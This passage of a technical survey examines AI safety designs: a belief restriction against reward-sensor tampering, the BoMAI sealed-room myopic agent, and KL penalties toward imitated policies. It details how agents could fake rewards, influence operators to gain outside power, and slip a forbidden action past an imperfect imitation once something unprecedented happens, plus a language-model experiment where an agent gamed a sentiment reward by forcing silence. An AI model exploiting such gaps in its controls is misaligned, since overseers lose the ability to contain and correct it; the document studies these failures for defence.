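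The proof uses a basic fact about Bayesian beliefs. Before seeing a piece of evidence, an agent must expect its average belief afterwards to equal its present belief. This holds only if the evidence arrives at the rates those beliefs predict, and the restriction ensures that it does. The agent can still learn from its reward, but it cannot choose an action in order to push its beliefs in a particular direction. The value of an action becomes

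$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s)$$

Observed reward no longer appears in the formula, so the agent gains nothing by faking it. It could still delude itself by accident, for example by fixing its sensor at 0 in a position where the reward would have been 0 anyway.

### How exact the restriction must be

The proof requires the two probabilities to match exactly, even in very unlikely states. It also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is intact and that the agent always has at least one permitted action. Everitt and Hutter ask how sensitive their result is to approximate agreement but do not answer the question.

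Their formulas give a partial answer. Suppose the restriction tolerates a difference of up to $\eta$ between $B$ and $C$ in the probability of any set of rewards. The observed reward an agent expects from an action can then exceed the action's expected true utility by at most

$$\eta\,(r_{\max}-r_{\min})$$

With rewards from −1 to 1 and a tolerance of 0.01, faking the reward can add at most 0.02 to an action's value. The chess agent's plan to lose would need a tolerance of 2/3. A small mismatch therefore reduces safety only slightly for a single action.

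Any agent with universal mixtures for $B$ and $C$ would need some tolerance when comparing probabilities. It can only approximate them, and no finite computation can confirm in general that two of them are equal, as with tied actions. If the agent required exact equality, it might never find an action it could certify as permitted.

Neither the bound nor the original proof covers a sequence of actions. An agent that was 99% sure of winning could fix its sensor at 1 and stay within a tolerance of 0.01. The sensor would still read 1 in the next game, so the agent would learn nothing from later rewards.

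Errors in $C$ can also be much more serious than a small mismatch. To obtain $C$, designers can choose a few states where they trust the sensor and solve for the beliefs about utility that reproduce $B$ there. If the sensor was stuck at the maximum, the agent would infer that the true utility function gives those states the maximum, and the stuck sensor would pass the test there, however small the tolerance.

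Everitt and Hutter also ran a toy experiment with 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four conditions of the sensor: intact, reversed, stuck at −3 and stuck at +3. An ordinary reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at +3. The restricted agent recovered $C$ accurately from two trusted states, and under most settings its only permitted choices were states with an intact sensor. The agent could move to any state and knew the result in advance, so the experiment confirms the proof under nearly ideal conditions but does not test how much error the design can withstand.

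### A sealed room and a single episode

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) keep reward as the agent's goal but limit what the agent could gain by seeking power. Their design, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward.

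BoMAI divides time into episodes and chooses its actions to maximize reward in the current episode only. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and any steps left in it count as zero reward. The agent can affect the outside world only through what the operator does after leaving. The episode's rewards are fixed by then, so taking over the world would not increase the reward the agent maximizes.

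The agent still has to learn this. As with the display and the camera, the agent cannot tell from past rewards whether its reward is the number the operator enters or the number in the computer's memory. If its reward is the number in memory, the agent might gain by persuading the operator to start an outside process that later changes that number.

Cohen and colleagues deal with this through the agent's prior. Each hypothesis is a program with two working memories. One is unlimited, but the program can use it only between episodes. During an episode, the program can use only the other, which has $\ell$ cells. The prior multiplies a hypothesis's weight by $\beta^{\ell}$, where $\beta$ is between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 1/2$, needing 40 extra cells divides a hypothesis's weight by about a trillion.

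This prior penalizes memory use, rather than computing time as speed priors do. A program can save memory by treating the outside world as frozen during an episode and updating it afterwards. If a program models the agent's words as changing the outside world and so affecting its current reward, it has to track both the room and the outside world. The penalty is meant to make the agent reject programs of this second kind.

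BoMAI explores by sometimes letting a human mentor take over for a whole episode. The probability that the mentor takes over is proportional to how much the agent expects to learn, up to a maximum of 1. Cohen and colleagues prove that the expected sum of the squares of these probabilities is finite, so requests for the mentor become rare. They also prove that the agent's reward per episode is eventually at least the mentor's, to within any chosen margin.

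### The safety theorem and its assumptions

Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. An agent that plans with a benign model has no incentive to affect the outside world. Their safety theorem is

$$\lim_{\beta\to 0}P\big[\text{from some episode on, the agent's model is always benign}\big]=1$$

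The result rests on these assumptions:

- The agent gives positive prior probability to the true environment and to the mentor's true policy, and its priors have finite entropy.
- Any sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true model does.
- No information leaves the room before the episode ends.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer that runs the algorithm.

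The proof starts from the fact that the agent's most probable model eventually becomes accurate. If $\beta$ is small enough, this model will probably also end up using no more memory than the true one. By the memory assumption, an accurate model that is not benign would use more memory than the true one, so the agent's model must then be benign from some point on.

In an appendix, Cohen and colleagues offer some evidence for the memory assumption from ten simulated control tasks in OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test environments. For each task, they took the smallest neural network among agents that scored above the median, measuring size by the width of the widest hidden layer. That width was 8 to 24 for tasks with two to four state variables, and 400 and 1,600 for two tasks with 24 variables.

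This is weak evidence, and Cohen and colleagues do not claim to settle the matter. The two largest tasks have the same number of variables, so that number cannot explain the fourfold difference between them. Several of the networks also learnt which actions to take, not how to predict the environment. The assumption concerns whether an accurate model of the room and the outside world needs more memory than one of the room alone. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing environments where one contains all of the other, but they found no existing data of that kind.

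### What "eventually" leaves unprotected

The theorem does not establish how many episodes the agent needs before its model becomes permanently benign. Cohen and colleagues have only an informal argument about the period before that. They expect the agent to learn early that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. The agent should take much longer to learn enough about the outside world, which it never sees directly, to plan anything dangerous there.

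A stronger memory penalty could lengthen this period. Suppose the true model needs 1,000 cells, a cruder model needs 100, and the two are otherwise equally probable at the start. The crude model then begins with an advantage of 900 bits if $\beta = 1/2$ and 9,000 bits if $\beta = 1/1024$, so the agent needs far more evidence to abandon it when $\beta$ is smaller. The crude model may not be benign, since the assumption applies only to accurate models. A smaller $\beta$ makes eventual safety more likely but can delay it, and for any fixed $\beta$ the theorem still allows some chance that the agent never becomes safe.

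An approximation can fail in a more basic way if its hypothesis class does not include the true environment. The agent's best available model might then never become accurate, and the proof would not rule out a non-benign model. BoMAI plans each episode with a single model, so an error that puts the wrong model slightly ahead can determine everything the agent does in that episode. The memory penalty therefore does not guarantee that safety declines gradually as errors grow.

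The room does not depend on the agent's beliefs, so even an agent with the wrong model can act outside only through the operator. A leak would also undermine the theorem. If the agent's words could reach the outside world and affect the agent's reward before the episode ended, the true model would not be benign, and learning it would give the agent a reason to seek power. Cohen and colleagues propose a glass chamber inside two concrete boxes separated by near-vacuums, with explosives that go off if the pressure rises. They think a nation or a large company could afford it.

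MC-AIXI would need one change before it could act as a BoMAI agent. Its planning horizon moves forward with each cycle, so an agent that plans 12 cycles ahead with three left in the episode also counts rewards from nine cycles of the next episode. The operator may have been outside by then, so the agent could gain reward by influencing what the operator does there. Counting even one cycle of the next episode creates this incentive, although the agent would then give up at most one cycle's reward to act on it. The programmer can keep the agent from counting these later rewards by stopping every search at the end of the episode.

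A context-tree agent would also be too limited to model the outside world, so an experiment could show that it lacks ambition without testing the memory penalty. BoMAI's inventors call it "wildly intractable", and neither it nor a faithful approximation of its prior has been run on a computer.

### Staying close to an imitated policy

Another approach is to let an agent seek reward but penalize it for behaving differently from a policy that people trust. Developers use this method when they train language models by reinforcement learning. The usual measure is the KL divergence of the agent's policy $\pi$ from a base policy $\beta$ (here a policy, not the memory penalty):

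$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$$

If the base policy takes an action with probability $p$, an agent that takes it with certainty has a KL divergence from the base policy of $\ln(1/p)$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Taking an action that the base policy never takes makes the divergence infinite, so any finite limit on the divergence rules it out.

In practice, the base policy is only an imitation of a trusted policy, learnt from the trusted policy's behaviour. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows how much this can matter. Suppose the trusted policy never takes a harmful action X. A Bayesian imitation still gives X a small probability, because the behaviour it learnt from can't rule X out.

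| Probability that the imitation gives to X | Cost of taking X with certainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite |
| 1 in 485 million | 20 nats |
| 1 in 22,026 | 10 nats |
| 1 in 100 | 4.6 nats |

With a budget of 20 nats, an imitation error of about one in 485 million is enough to remove the prohibition. Such an error would barely affect a test of how well the imitation predicts the trusted policy. An agent can therefore be infinitely far from the trusted policy even when it is close to the imitation and the imitation is close to the trusted policy.

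### Waiting for something new

The main theorem in the paper concerns an imitation that uses Solomonoff's universal prior. Cohen and colleagues take any hypothesis about how the trusted people behave and construct a variant of it. The variant makes the same predictions until some event $E$ happens for the first time, after which it predicts that the people will maximize a utility function $U$ almost perfectly. The variant needs about

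$$\Delta = K(U)+K(E)+K(v\,\xi(h))+c$$

extra bits. Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $v$ is the level of performance to reach, $\xi(h)$ is the imitation's probability for the history so far, and $c$ is a small constant for the code that carries out the search.

Until $E$ happens, no data can distinguish the variant from the original, so the variant keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the original's weight. The dogmatic prior uses a similar construction. When $E$ happens, the imitation must assign a probability of at least about $2^{-\Delta}$ to a policy that pursues $U$ at the expense of everything else. The agent can then switch to that policy using at most about $\Delta$ bits of its budget in total, even if the people it imitates would never do so. Before $E$, it can behave normally and save its budget.

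This bound is lower for simpler events. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet occurred, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest remaining event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit.

An appendix extends the argument to computable approximations of the imitation. As the approximation and the planner get more computing time, the constraint becomes weak whenever something unprecedented happens. A weak approximation may not have this problem if it cannot represent hypotheses that combine ordinary behaviour with a later switch to planning.

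A context-tree imitation could not represent the full switch, but it never gives an action zero probability. In a context that has not occurred before, its newest leaves give each bit a probability of 1/2, so the penalty for a two-bit action could be as low as 1.4 nats based on those leaves alone. Shorter trees may give the action a lower probability because people never took it in similar situations, which would raise the penalty. No published work appears to examine how well this penalty protects an agent.

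### The teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, a language model. The agent played a teacher in a conversation. The unmodified model played the student and was also the base policy. A program rated how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and the agent received this rating as its reward. Each conversation lasted at most 256 tokens, the pieces of text that a language model handles.

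The researchers gave the agent a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation because they had trouble making the usual per-token penalty work. Three training runs used a budget of 20 nats and four used 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others.

The 20-nat agents learnt to say nothing. The student then tended to say nothing too, and an empty reply counts as neutral and earns a reward of 0.5. The agents also used single instead of double line spacing to fit in more replies. The strategy used most of its nats at the start, since the base model readily continues a silence once the pattern is clear. The 10-nat agents used most of their budget on the same strategy but could not force silence every time.

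GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of conversations. It rated the base model's teacher better than the 10-nat agent's in 84.7% of pairs and better than the 20-nat agent's in 88.7%, and rated the 10-nat agent's better than the 20-nat agent's in 82.3%. When the conversations were twice as long but the total budget was not increased, the 20-nat agents left a larger share of their turns empty, while the 10-nat agents left about the same share empty. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per token is low.

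Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the model's training data contains such a silent teacher. If they are right, the agent was further from human behaviour than its 10-nat distance from the model suggests, but they did not measure this directly. Mixtral is also not an explicit Bayesian imitation. Silence made the agent a bad teacher but not a dangerous one, and it is a simple strategy whether or not it earns a high reward. The experiment therefore supports the claim that an agent can redirect an imitation into simple behaviour while staying close to it, but not the theorem's claim that near-optimal behaviour is itself simple.

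### A more cautious imitation

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the average over hypotheses with a minimum. Their pessimistic imitation keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the trusted policy and gives each action the lowest probability any of them assigns. If one hypothesis gives an action a probability of 0.02 and another gives it 0, their equally weighted average is 0.01 and their minimum is 0. These minimums can add up to less than one, and in the original design the imitation asks a person for help with probability equal to the shortfall.

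If the true policy $\mu$ is in the set, the pessimistic imitation $\nu_\alpha$ never gives an action a higher probability than $\mu$ does. It follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu_\alpha)\ge\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$$

Limiting the agent's distance from the imitation therefore also limits its distance from the trusted policy. The penalty is again infinite for any action the trusted policy never takes.

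Keeping the true policy in the set is difficult. The parameter $\alpha$ determines how much weight a hypothesis needs to remain there, and the guarantee holds with probability $1-\delta$ if $\alpha$ is below $\delta$ times the true policy's prior weight. If that weight is $2^{-100}$ and $\delta$ is 1%, $\alpha$ has to be below $10^{-32}$. The agent must then consider hypotheses that an ordinary approximation would discard as negligible.

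The proof also indicates which errors are safe, although Cohen and colleagues do not discuss them in these terms. Adding hypotheses or underestimating probabilities can only make the imitation more cautious. The agent asks for help more often, which makes it less useful, but its guarantee still holds. But if the approximation leaves out the one hypothesis that forbids X, or assigns X a probability of only one in 485 million instead of 0, a 20-nat budget may permit X.

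Cohen and colleagues could not test this design because nobody knows how to approximate it efficiently. They suggest that a group of separately trained models might be a start. But they are reluctant to recommend this approach where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers all the relevant hypotheses.

In a related experiment, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) applies pessimism to a reward model, which is learnt from human preferences, instead of to an imitation. With an ordinary reward model, policies trained with a KL penalty did much better than those trained without one. With the pessimistic reward model, the policies without the penalty did better, even though they moved far from the base policy. This result suggests that a cautious reward model can sometimes replace the penalty, but the experiment did not test whether a cautious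 imitation can make the penalty reliable.

An agent that has only demonstrations cannot calculate its divergence from the expert, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)$, a difficulty that also affects any attempt to bypass the imitation. It can estimate the reverse, $\mathrm{KL}(\mu\,\|\,\pi)$, which *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning* (2025) uses as its constraint. The reverse divergence penalizes an agent for failing to do what the expert does, but is much more lenient about actions the expert never takes. If an agent takes such a harmful action 1% of the time and otherwise copies the expert, its penalty is only about 0.01 nats.
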